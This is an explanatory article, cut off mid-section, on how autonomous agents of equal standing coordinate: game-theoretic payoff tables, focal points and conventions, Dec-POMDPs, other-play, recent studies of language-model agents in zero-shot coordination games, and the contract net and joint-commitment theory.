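# How autonomous agents of equal standing coordinate with each other and with people

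## What are peer agents, and what do they have to settle between them?

Peer agents are autonomous agents that have no authority to command one another. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program, or a language-model agent, which makes decisions using a large language model that can use tools and send messages. Much of the literature also counts people as agents, though whether a person and a program can be peers is a harder question. The term "agent" has no agreed definition, as Stone and Veloso acknowledged in their survey of the field, *Multiagent Systems* (2000). They defined it as an entity with goals, actions and knowledge of its domain.

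Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. If one party has enough information and authority to assign every agent its action, that party is a central controller, and the agents have little to work out among themselves. Peer agents have no central controller, so they have to make their actions fit together in some other way.

A small example contains most of the difficulties. Agents A and B work for different people, and both need the same server this afternoon.

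### Authority, skill and information

Authority comes in degrees. In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) described a spectrum from superior and subordinate at one end to peers at the other, and doubted that any real relationship is exactly at either end. A manager can override an employee's task, but the employee can stall or quit. An employee will often defer to a colleague of the same grade who has been there longer.

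A and B are peers because neither can give the other a binding order. They may be unequal in everything else. A may run on a much stronger model, and B may know that the server goes down for maintenance at five. A supervisor and the agents under it can also differ in what they know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) concerns a supervisor agent that hands subtasks to specialist agents but cannot fully observe them, partly because each model can process only a limited amount of text at once and partly because nobody can work out a model's reasoning from its parameters. That supervisor can still give orders, but B cannot order A to plan around the maintenance, even though B knows about it.

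### One server, three situations

Suppose the afternoon has two slots, early and late, and the server can run only one job at a time. If both agents start in the same slot, both jobs crash and cannot run again today. Each agent picks a slot without knowing the other's pick. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, and each cell below lists A's payoff first.

In the first situation, the agents share one goal. Their principals are writing a report together and need both results by evening, in either order.

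| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| **A early** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **A late** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell are the same because the agents share a goal. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If A is early and B is late, A's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it alone switches to late, and the same happens to B if it alone switches to early. So this is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse order. Nothing in the table favours one over the other, though a convention might. Goodwill does not help either, because if each agent leaves the early slot to the other, both take the late slot and crash. Durfee and Rosenschein made this point in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), comparing such agents to people who get in each other's way while trying to be useful.

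In the second situation, the goals are separate but compatible. A has to run a forecast and B has to run a backup. Both jobs fit into the afternoon, but each principal would like their result sooner.

| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| **A early** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A late** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The same two pairs of choices are equilibria, but now A does better in one and B in the other. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with set probabilities. This game also has a third equilibrium, in which each agent picks the early slot with probability 3/5. If A does so, B can expect 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from going early and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from going late, so B gains nothing by switching, and by symmetry neither does A. But they crash with probability 9/25 + 4/25,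 or 52 per cent, and each expects only 1.2. Both would do better in either of the other equilibria, where even the agent with the worse slot gets 2.

Only the order of the payoffs matters in the first two equilibria, so replacing 3 and 2 with 300 and 2 would not change them. Once chance is involved, the size of the payoffs matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls this the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility. A payoff of 3 for A also doesn't mean that A's principal is as pleased as B's principal is with a 3, so a fair split is harder to discuss than the table suggests.

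In the third situation, the agents cannot both meet their goals, because each job needs the whole afternoon and each deadline is tonight. An agent can run its job or give way, and one that gives way can at least warn its principal in time for them to make other plans.

| | B runs | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

The equilibria are the two cells in which exactly one agent gives way. Both agents want to avoid the crash, but in either equilibrium one of them misses its deadline, and the table does not determine which. They need bargaining or a rule to settle that. Because the outcome is open, either agent can also try a threat. If A convinces B that A will run no matter what, B's best reply is to give way.

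### Why nobody is in charge

A controller with authority over both agents would pick a cell, but often no such controller exists, most often because the agents have different owners. Stone and Veloso describe a tyre maker that buys its lug nuts from another company. A single system to run the whole production process would need a model of how both firms work internally, and neither firm is likely to give up the information or the control. Two firms might reach an agreement, but Stone and Veloso think separate agents become necessary when there are several. They find the same problem inside one hospital, where nurses may want short stays for patients and X-ray operators may want their machines busy. In the server example, a controller would have to ask each principal how much the early slot is worth to them, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

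The other reasons are practical. If one processor or agent controls everything, a single failure can bring down the whole system. A controller also adds delay. In *MPAC*, which presents a protocol for agents with different principals, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) timed three agents on a code review. When a human relayed messages one at a time, the job took 131.76 seconds, including 68.65 on coordination. Under the protocol, it took 27.38 seconds, including 3.02 on coordination. The agents' total deciding time changed little, from 63.11 seconds to 57.13. Because that second total is longer than the whole job took under the protocol, the agents must have been deciding in parallel.

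The protocol's own designers ran this single benchmark, and they compared the protocol only with a queue that had a person in it. The result shows the drawbacks of queueing, but not that peers beat a fast automatic controller. The protocol also has a central component, a session coordinator, which puts all changes to the shared files into one order and, in one of the protocol's two modes, must authorise each change before it goes ahead. But no party is entitled to decide between the principals' aims.

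Central control is also reasonable where it is available. Stone and Veloso recommend it when the problem provides a global view, or when agents cannot act in parallel and the results of their actions are certain. One server with one owner may well be such a case. If the IT department owns the machine and both principals accept its decisions, a booking page would settle the matter.

### From one owner to many

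Research began with that easier arrangement in distributed problem solving, a field that took shape around 1980. Researchers split one large problem among several programs, all built to solve it. In the Contract Net, a program announced a task, suitable programs sent honest estimates of how well they could do it, and the best bidder got the job, with no payment. Durfee and Rosenschein recount how other researchers then dropped the assumption that agents would do as their builders told them. These researchers borrowed from economics the idea of an agent that pursues its own benefit, and asked under what conditions such agents would be truthful or share fairly. At first, "multi-agent system" referred only to this second line of work. The distinction was never clean, since even agents with a common goal can distract and obstruct one another, and an observer could not tell the two kinds of system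 apart by watching them. The many-owner case now includes ordinary software. Qian and colleagues give the example of two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files. On their reading, A2A, a current protocol for passing tasks between agents, still assumes a single principal. In *The Age of AI Societies* (2026), Jennings, who has worked on such systems for decades, describes the technology as new but based on old science.

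### What autonomy adds

Luck and d'Inverno (1996), in *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling*, explain why an agent would help another that it wasn't built to serve. They define an object as something with abilities, and an agent as an object that serves some goal, so even a table holding up a computer counts as an agent. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals. A riveting robot, for example, might have one motivation to finish panels and another to avoid overheating. Such an agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves its own motivations. Luck and d'Inverno therefore use "cooperation" only for parties that can refuse. A user engages a computer terminal but cooperates with a secretary, because the secretary can withdraw at any point.

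In their example, anyone who wants a colleague's pencil has to negotiate with the colleague. Likewise, if A is using the server, B has to negotiate with A, and A needs a reason to let B have it. B's principal might pay, or B might give up tomorrow's early slot. A might have instructions to accommodate other teams, or the two agents might share a goal, as in the first table.

The same two researchers, d'Inverno and Luck, took a harder line in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction* (1996), calling autonomous agents selfish and saying that benevolence has no place in modelling them. No behaviour could disprove that agents are selfish in their sense, because they also hold that an agent adopts even an altruistic goal to satisfy a selfish motivation. They also required a truly autonomous agent to generate its goals from within, which would rule out any language-model agent that simply takes its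 goal from its principal. The weaker claim that B's designer cannot take A's helpfulness for granted avoids both problems. A's builder may have made it obliging, but B cannot see that from outside and learns the effect of a request only by observing what A does next.

Promise theory starts from the same independence and describes what agents can tell each other about their future behaviour. Burgess proposed it in 2004, drawing on work on CFEngine, software for running data centres in which each machine manages itself. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) he restates its basic rule that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. A promise here is a declared intention that may turn out to be wrong, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) states that it is neither a guarantee nor an obligation.

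An exchange takes two promises. Suppose A promises B the server from three to five, which Burgess writes as $A \xrightarrow{+b_A} B$. This achieves nothing until B promises to accept, $B \xrightarrow{-b_B} A$. B may accept only from four to six, in which case B gets the server for the overlap, $b_A \cap b_B$, from four to five. If A instead tells B to take the late slot without any such promises, Burgess calls the message an imposition. He expects little from it, since B may not have noticed it and has no particular reason to comply. A promise can also be conditional. For example, A can promise to be off the server by three if its data arrive by one. But the data come from a third agent, and A cannot promise that they will be on time, so A should tell B that it is relying on that agent.

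Burgess concludes from this that the receiver has the final say over any exchange and therefore bears the responsibility for it. On this view, B should have arranged an alternative in case A overran. This is sound engineering advice but a harsh way to assign blame, and in this example there is no second server. Burgess partly concedes the point when he writes that an agent with no choice of supplier has effectively promised away its independence.

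*A static theory of promises* (2008) sets out Burgess's view that even subordination consists in keeping voluntary promises, since soldiers can refuse orders. This stretches the meaning of "voluntary", because a soldier who refuses may go to prison. Still, describing command this way prompts a designer to ask, at every link in a hierarchy, what happens when an order is not carried out.

### Fitting together, helping, and serving a principal

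Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, whether or not the goals are the same. Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit, even when an agent could gain by not doing so. Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* (1999) similarly separates wanting to work together from knowing how to. In the second table, A and B coordinate if A goes early and B goes late, even if each is only looking after itself. If A's forecast would improve by running past three, into B's slot, and A stops on time anyway, A is cooperating. The two polite agents who both went late were willing to work together but failed to coordinate. Usage varies, and Baker and colleagues call the mere sharing of information cooperation and rank it below coordination.

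Coordination is also separate from alignment with a principal, which is the fit between what an agent pursues and what its principal wants. A fully aligned agent can still cause trouble for its peers. Both principals in the second table want their results early, and if both agents take the early slot, both jobs crash even though neither agent has disobeyed anyone. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2026) proposes a research field around this gap. The field would aim to make groups of agents compatible with each other, whereas alignment work makes single models compatible with people. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), an earlier version, traces poor joint outcomes to misaligned incentives or incompatible designs. Incompatible designs can cause failures without any conflict. For example, A might reserve the server by leaving a lock file on it and B by sending an email, so that neither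 notices the other's booking. Both versions set out an agenda, and experiments are still needed to find out how often well-aligned agents collide in practice.

### What A and B have to settle

A and B first have to choose actions that fit together, such as one going early and the other late. They also have to decide who does what. If both jobs read the same large data set, one agent has to load it, and they lose the afternoon if each leaves it to the other. Finally, they have to settle how to divide the gains. One agent gains 3 and the other 2, and B may want something in return for going second.

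Finally, each agent has to decide whom to believe. When A reports that it will finish by three, B cannot look inside A's job to check, and it has to start preparing its own job before then. The problem is worse in the third situation, because an agent whose deadline could easily move has a strong incentive to say that it is fixed. Qian and colleagues designed their protocol on the assumption that agents with different principals may have incentives to misreport.

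## How can peers choose matching actions without talking?

When either order at the server works equally well, A and B can't work out which slot to take from the payoffs alone. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. The agents need more information, which both must have and use in the same way.

### What a shared signal is worth

In the version of the game where the early slot pays 3 and the late slot pays 2, each agent expects only 1.2 at the equilibrium where both choose at random. Each agent picks the early slot three times in five, but this bias lowers the expected payoff very little. If both agents pick the early slot with the same probability $p$, each expects $3p(1-p) + 2p(1-p) = 5p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1.25, so each agent would gain only 0.05 if each tossed a fair coin instead.

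If both agents see the same coin flip and understand that heads means A goes first and tails means B does, they never crash, and each gets 2.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since that only causes a crash. Game theorists call such a plan a correlated equilibrium. Almost all of the loss in the original game comes from the lack of a shared signal.

Suppose instead that the agents must store their results in the same archive, X or Y. If both pick X, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If both pick Y, the payoffs swap, and if they pick different archives, they get nothing. At the mixed equilibrium, A picks X with probability 3/5 and B picks X with probability 2/5. They match 48 per cent of the time, and each again expects 1.2, which is less than either agent gets from any match.

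Mathematically, this is the server game with B's two options renamed. But two copies of one program that always give the same answer will succeed every time with the archives, where they need to match. They will crash every time at the server, because splitting roles requires something that distinguishes the agents.

### Focal points

People often do far better than chance at matching. In a 1950s questionnaire, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people, many of them Yale students, where two people should meet in New York if they had not arranged a place. A large share chose the information desk under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes a simpler example, in which two people win a reward if they name the same positive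 integer. People typically say 1, even though there are infinitely many options.

Schelling explained the popularity of Grand Central in a 2005 interview with Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*. Most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where all their trains arrived at that station. When he put the question to later students, who no longer shared that experience, they almost never gave that answer, even though the payoffs were the same.

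He first thought about the problem on a road trip, after he and a friend lost each other in San Antonio. The three travellers then spent an afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again. They wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out, and that public transport reaches. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three men chose the post office, because they had been collecting their mail at post offices along the way. Two agents from different companies can probably narrow the options by similar reasoning, but they may have no shared habit to help them choose among those that remain.

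### Conventions and common knowledge

If the same problem keeps coming back, whatever worked last time becomes the obvious choice. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea in his book *Convention* (1969), and *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* notes that he started from Schelling's games of pure coordination. For Lewis, a convention is a regular way of acting in a recurring coordination problem. Nearly everyone in the group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the right in the United States fits this definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that eating and sleeping do not, although everyone does them.

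A convention needs no explicit agreement. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. Language must also have started without one, because people could not have agreed on what words mean before they had any words. The forum post *Agents synchronization* argues that nobody asks a worker to consent to the value of money, and that the worker accepts it only because other people will too. Conventions suit peers well because each agent has its own reason to conform, so nobody needs the authority to force it to.

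Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone in the group knows that the others conform, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first to analyse the idea explicitly. Common knowledge is stronger than mutual knowledge, in which each person knows a fact but may know nothing about what the others know. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Common Knowledge* entry, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each could still believe that nobody else knows.

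Two agents can both know a rule and still crash the server if one doubts that the other knows it. Suppose the IT department emails both agents a rule that they should go in alphabetical order, and both read it. A suspects that B's spam filter caught the email, so A expects B to take the early slot, which B prefers. A takes the late slot to avoid a crash. B follows the rule and also takes the late slot, and both jobs are lost. Lewis's endless series is probably too strict as a description of real conventions, because a driver needs only reasonable confidence that oncoming cars will keep to their side. But A was wrong at the second level of the series, about whether B knew the rule, and a confirmation that B had read the email would have prevented the mistake.

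### Problems with many steps

In the server game, each agent chooses only once. Most real tasks take many steps, and the agents see different things along the way. Researchers often model such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Dec-POMDPs cover only fully cooperative problems, in which all the agents receive the same reward.

At each step the world is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may reveal only part of that state, and chooses an action $a_i$. The agents' joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$ produces a shared reward $R$ and moves the world to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. Everything that agent $i$ has seen and done so far is its history $\tau_i$. Its policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action after each history. The agents want a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1,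 \dots, \pi_M)$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. If A sees that its data have arrived and B sees the notice about maintenance, B's policy has to work well whatever A may have seen.

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions per step, an agent can meet 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different observation histories in three steps. It therefore has $2^{14}$, or 16,384, fixed plans, and a pair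 of agents has about 268 million combinations. At five steps the pair has about $2 \times 10^{37}$.

Designers of large systems settle for approximate solutions, usually from reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. Finding a good plan is hard for a central controller too, but once it has one, it can give each agent its part. Even with unlimited computing power, peers can fail to coordinate when several joint policies are equally good, because two designers may choose different optimal policies and build agents whose actions don't match.

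### Why self-play misleads

Designers commonly train an agent by self-play, in which it plays with a copy of itself. For peers, the score that matters comes from cross-play, in which the agent plays with a partner that someone else developed. Zero-shot coordination requires such partners to succeed the first time they meet. Their designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on the policies it produces.

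*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show how agents trained in self-play can fail with strangers. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent in self-play soon settles on one of the 1-point levers, always matches its copy, and gets a perfect score. Another team's agent may well settle on a different 1-point lever. If the two choices are independent, the agents match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is unique, so both agents could choose it without any contact, but self-play will never choose it because it scores lower in training.

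Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, and there are $9!$, or 362,880, of them. None moves the 0.9 lever. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play instead maximises

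$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)),$$

the average score when a relabelling drawn at random from the full set $\Phi$ scrambles the partner's policy.

Suppose the policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls a 1-point lever. Both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q^2$. Both pull a 1-point lever with probability $(1-q)^2$, and after the scrambling they match one time in nine. The expected score is therefore $0.9q^2 + (1-q)^2/9$. It is about 0.11 at $q = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q = 1$, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

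Hu and colleagues proved that scrambling one player's labels gives the right score for two designers who cannot coordinate their labels. Relabelling both players in the same way does not change the score. Applying a second random relabelling to both therefore leaves the average as it was, and the two players now have independent random labels, as they would if each designer had broken the ties alone. An agent whose partner uses other-play can therefore do no better than use it too. In every training game, each agent sees the same world under its own random relabelling. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes a related approach that restricts agents to policies that respect the symmetries, which also leads both players to the 0.9 lever.

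Hu and colleagues then tested agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints about colour or number. The highest score is 25. Swapping the colours doesn't change the rules, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, and agents from every method scored about 24 with their training partners. In cross-play, agents trained with the basic method scored 2.52. One of them hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised it to 17.65 without other-play, and the two together raised it to 22.07. Symmetry was therefore only part of the problem. Even with other-play,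 some agents and their copies used a hint of any colour to mean one particular move, and swapping colours doesn't affect that convention.

Symmetry also cannot break some ties. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-round lever game in which players see each other's first choice before choosing again. Players who matched in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Other-play rates the two policies equally, because relabelling the levers doesn't change what "repeat" and "switch" mean. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they will not match. Most people would probably repeat automatically, which suggests that repeating is a focal point the mathematics leaves out.

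Other-play also depends on a convention, because both designers have to agree on how to choose a lever, even though they no longer have to agree on which one.

### Language models and the cat-and-dog problem

Other-play deliberately ignores labels of the kind Schelling's respondents relied on. Language-model agents receive a game as text, so labels and their associations can again influence which actions they choose. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this helps agents coordinate, using two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each action as it comes up. A code agent writes a program for both roles in advance, and the researchers pair one role from its program with the other role from another agent's. The instructions explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it.

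Their central example is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both without penalty. She can also remove the wall for a 5-point penalty. Bob then sees the animal and guesses correctly, leaving the pair with 10 − 5 = 5 points. Either player can also end the game early for a guaranteed reward, which is 1 point if Alice ends it and 0.5 if Bob does.

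Alice could use the light to tell Bob the answer and earn the full 10, but nothing determines whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, the expected payoff is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0$. More generally, if Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $20p - 10$. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so Alice should do that unless she is more than 75 per cent sure of how Bob will read the light.

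Most of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat. In one recorded game it acknowledged in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, then called its own code the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Some models did worse and turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, got it right by removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they saw only a light.

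Hayler and colleagues ran nine games with text agents, pairing each of two models with a copy of itself. The table shows how often a pair scored low enough for the researchers to count it as a failure, such as 0 or below in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the pair must settle | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Whether to rely on a signal with no agreed meaning | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | A signalling code, over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
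| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | The same, when nobody knows which button sends which signal | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | A code with one best version | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | A code with two equally good versions | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses first | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who gives way | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix game | One cell of a large grid | 34% | 22% |
| Permuted levers | The same lever out of five, over ten rounds | 2% | 2% |

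The researchers concluded that the agents did badly in seven of the nine, all except the tunnel and the levers. They set a strict standard, counting Grok's 4 per cent as a high rate for so simple a game. But the good result with the levers is partly due to a lenient threshold. A pair failed only if it scored nothing in ten rounds, and the average pair matched in just six or seven of them. In the tunnel, agents that block each other can try again on the next turn, so an accidental difference between them is enough to break the tie.

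Code agents were more brittle. In Cat and Dog, their programs averaged 9.75 when the same program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with a second program from the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program from a different model. Many programs were written to use alphabetical order, but they did not all order the words the same way. A common choice was to put *cat* before *dog* and *on* before *off*, which matches "cat" to "on", although *off* comes first alphabetically. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and produced the opposite matching. A German description would also disrupt the alphabetical rule, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

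The same habit worked very well in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where most of the programs settled on the same alphabetical code and different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 together. A method that ignores labels would have taken a safe option worth 8. In the original Tiny Hanabi, which has a single best code, the alphabetical code competed with it and the average was only 6.48. Hayler and colleagues reproduced this conflict in another game, where one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow on it. Either lever would have been a good focal point on its own, but with both present, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

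### More reasoning, and knowing that the partner is a copy

More reasoning helped some models and not others. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to assume that a shared code existed. The changes in Grok 4.1 Fast's scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the wall in 0 per cent of trials at low effort and 74 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11 per cent at high effort, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed it in about 75 per cent.

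The agents coordinated poorly when Hayler and colleagues told them that an identical model was playing the other role. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall in about 5 per cent of trials and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its signal was useless even to a copy. Knowing that the partner was a copy could have helped, because an agent could ask itself what it would do in its partner's place and rely on the answer.

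Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found more encouraging results. They ran about 53,000 trials of one-shot games with thirteen models and always told them that the other players ran the same model. On their scale, 0 is the joint payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 the worst. In the archive game above, randomising independently, which earns each player 1.2, would score 0, and both picking X would score 1. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 at every number of options from two to ten, and reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna was also well above 0. Eleven smaller open models mostly made modest gains, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. In games between teams, which only the smaller models played, most scores fell below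 0 once each agent had three options.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model about its copies and never tested the models without that information, so we can't tell from their scores whether it helped. They also set zero at the worst equilibrium, so an agent can score above zero and still fall far short of the safe option, which Hayler and colleagues used as their standard. The games also differ. Two copies choosing between X and Y face the same kind of question, so one shared bias is enough for them to match. In Cat and Dog, Alice decides what to send and Bob decides how to read it, and a model's habits in one role may not fit its habits in the other.

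Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the poor scores in role-splitting games to symmetry, since identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice. But in the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players had to differ, which two copies with exactly the same input could not do. With two options and equal payoffs, such copies can do no better than choose at random and differ half the time, which is the equilibrium and would score 0. The copies' inputs must therefore have differed. Most likely one was Player 1 and the other Player 2, although unequal payoffs could also have distinguished them. If so, the stronger model used a difference between the players, much as A and B could use the alphabet.

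### A shared statement of principles

Other-play works because designers all use the same training method. Hayler and colleagues tried a similar approach for language models, in which every designer adds the same short text to the agent's instructions. Their handwritten version rules out any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that the players could equally well swap. They call it a coordination-friendly definition.

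In Cat and Dog, the statement worked for every pairing of text agents tested. All sixteen combinations of four models as Alice and Bob scored exactly 5 in every game, though each combination played only five games. Worked examples of good coordination in other games did not achieve this. The statement lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. Code agents gained much less outside Cat and Dog. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, their average score across models dropped from 9.53 to 7.10 because the statement discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked so well.

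An automated search that used only Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge produced a shorter statement, which recommends actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with this statement than with the handwritten one, and programs from different models improved modestly. Neither statement improved the text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

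Caution lowers scores when agents have time to build a convention. In the ten-round signalling game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 without the handwritten statement. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues accept the lower score as better than an occasional disaster, which is reasonable for a vehicle but less so for two agents that share a server every day.

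The statement was least useful when one agent had to go first. On Brittle Bridge, which collapses if both agents stay on it too long, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each agent waited for the other to step on. The agents at the server face the same problem. The statement gives them no acceptable way to choose an order, because any order could equally be reversed.

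## How do peers divide shared work and keep their commitments?

Once A and B can send messages, they can settle who takes the early slot with a single message. For larger jobs, agents have to decide who does which part, do their own parts or admit that they can't, and make the parts fit together at the end. Between about 1980 and 2000, researchers worked out ways to assign tasks and hold agents to their commitments. In experiments from 2026, language-model agents often failed to make their parts fit together, even after exchanging many messages about it.

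### The contract net

In the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, agents assign tasks by inviting bids. Suppose agent A is writing a sales report and needs agent B or C to clean the data.

A starts by broadcasting an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (here, access to the sales database), the information each bid should give (here, how many minutes the bidder would need), and a closing time. Agents that meet the conditions compare the task with others announced to them and decide whether to bid. B bids 30 minutes and C bids 40. When bidding closes, A awards the task to B and sends the full specification. A is now the manager and B the contractor, but only for this task. B may send progress reports while it works, and it finishes by sending a final report that contains the clean data. A can end the contract early.

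B chose to bid and A chose B, so neither needed standing authority over the other. B can also announce part of the work and become the manager of a fourth agent. At the same time, A can work as B's contractor on another job.

The trouble starts when A has a second task. It also needs charts of last year's sales, and the agents' working times differ.

| | Clean the data | Draw the charts |
|---|---|---|
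| **B** | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| **C** | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |

If A announces the cleaning first, B wins it. When A announces the charts, B bids 65 minutes, because it has to finish the cleaning before it can start, and C bids 90. B wins again, so A gets everything after 65 minutes and C does nothing. If C had cleaned the data while B drew the charts, A would have had both after 40 minutes. Each award went to the best bid at the time, but the overall result was slower because the protocol settles one task at a time and never reopens an award. Announcing both tasks at once doesn't solve this, because B could truthfully bid 30 and 35 minutes, win both, and deliver one late.

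Smith could assume honest bids, but an agent with a different principal might bid high to avoid the work, or bid low to win it and then overrun. The protocol has no penalty for either. It can also produce a lot of traffic, since announcing one job to 99 other agents may bring 99 bids. If the agent doing the job crashes halfway through, the agent that assigned it finds out only because no report arrives.

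A also has to know how to divide the work before it can announce any of it. A learns from the bids how long each piece will take, but not whether the cleaned data will have the columns that the charting program needs.

### The duty to tell

The award doesn't settle what B owes A if circumstances change. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque answered this in *Teamwork* (1991), which developed a paper they had written with José Nunes a year earlier. They started by defining a single agent's commitment. An agent has a persistent goal $p$, relative to a reason $q$, if it believes that $p$ is false, wants $p$ to become true, and will keep wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that $q$ no longer holds. For example, $p$ could be "the report is finished" and $q$ "the client wants the report".

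Two agents with the same persistent goal are not yet a team. If A hears that the client has cancelled, A can drop the goal and leave B working. To prevent this, Cohen and Levesque defined a weaker goal that survives the discovery. An agent has a weak achievement goal $p$, relative to $q$ and with respect to a team, if one of these is true:

- It does not yet believe that $p$ is true, and it wants $p$ to become true.
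- It believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that $q$ no longer holds, and it wants the whole team to mutually believe this.

A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve $p$, relative to $q$, when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
2. They mutually know that they all want $p$ to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it can never be true, or that $q$ no longer holds, they will go on mutually believing that each of them has $p$ as a weak achievement goal. This condition is itself true and mutually known.

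Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, except that the belief may be wrong.

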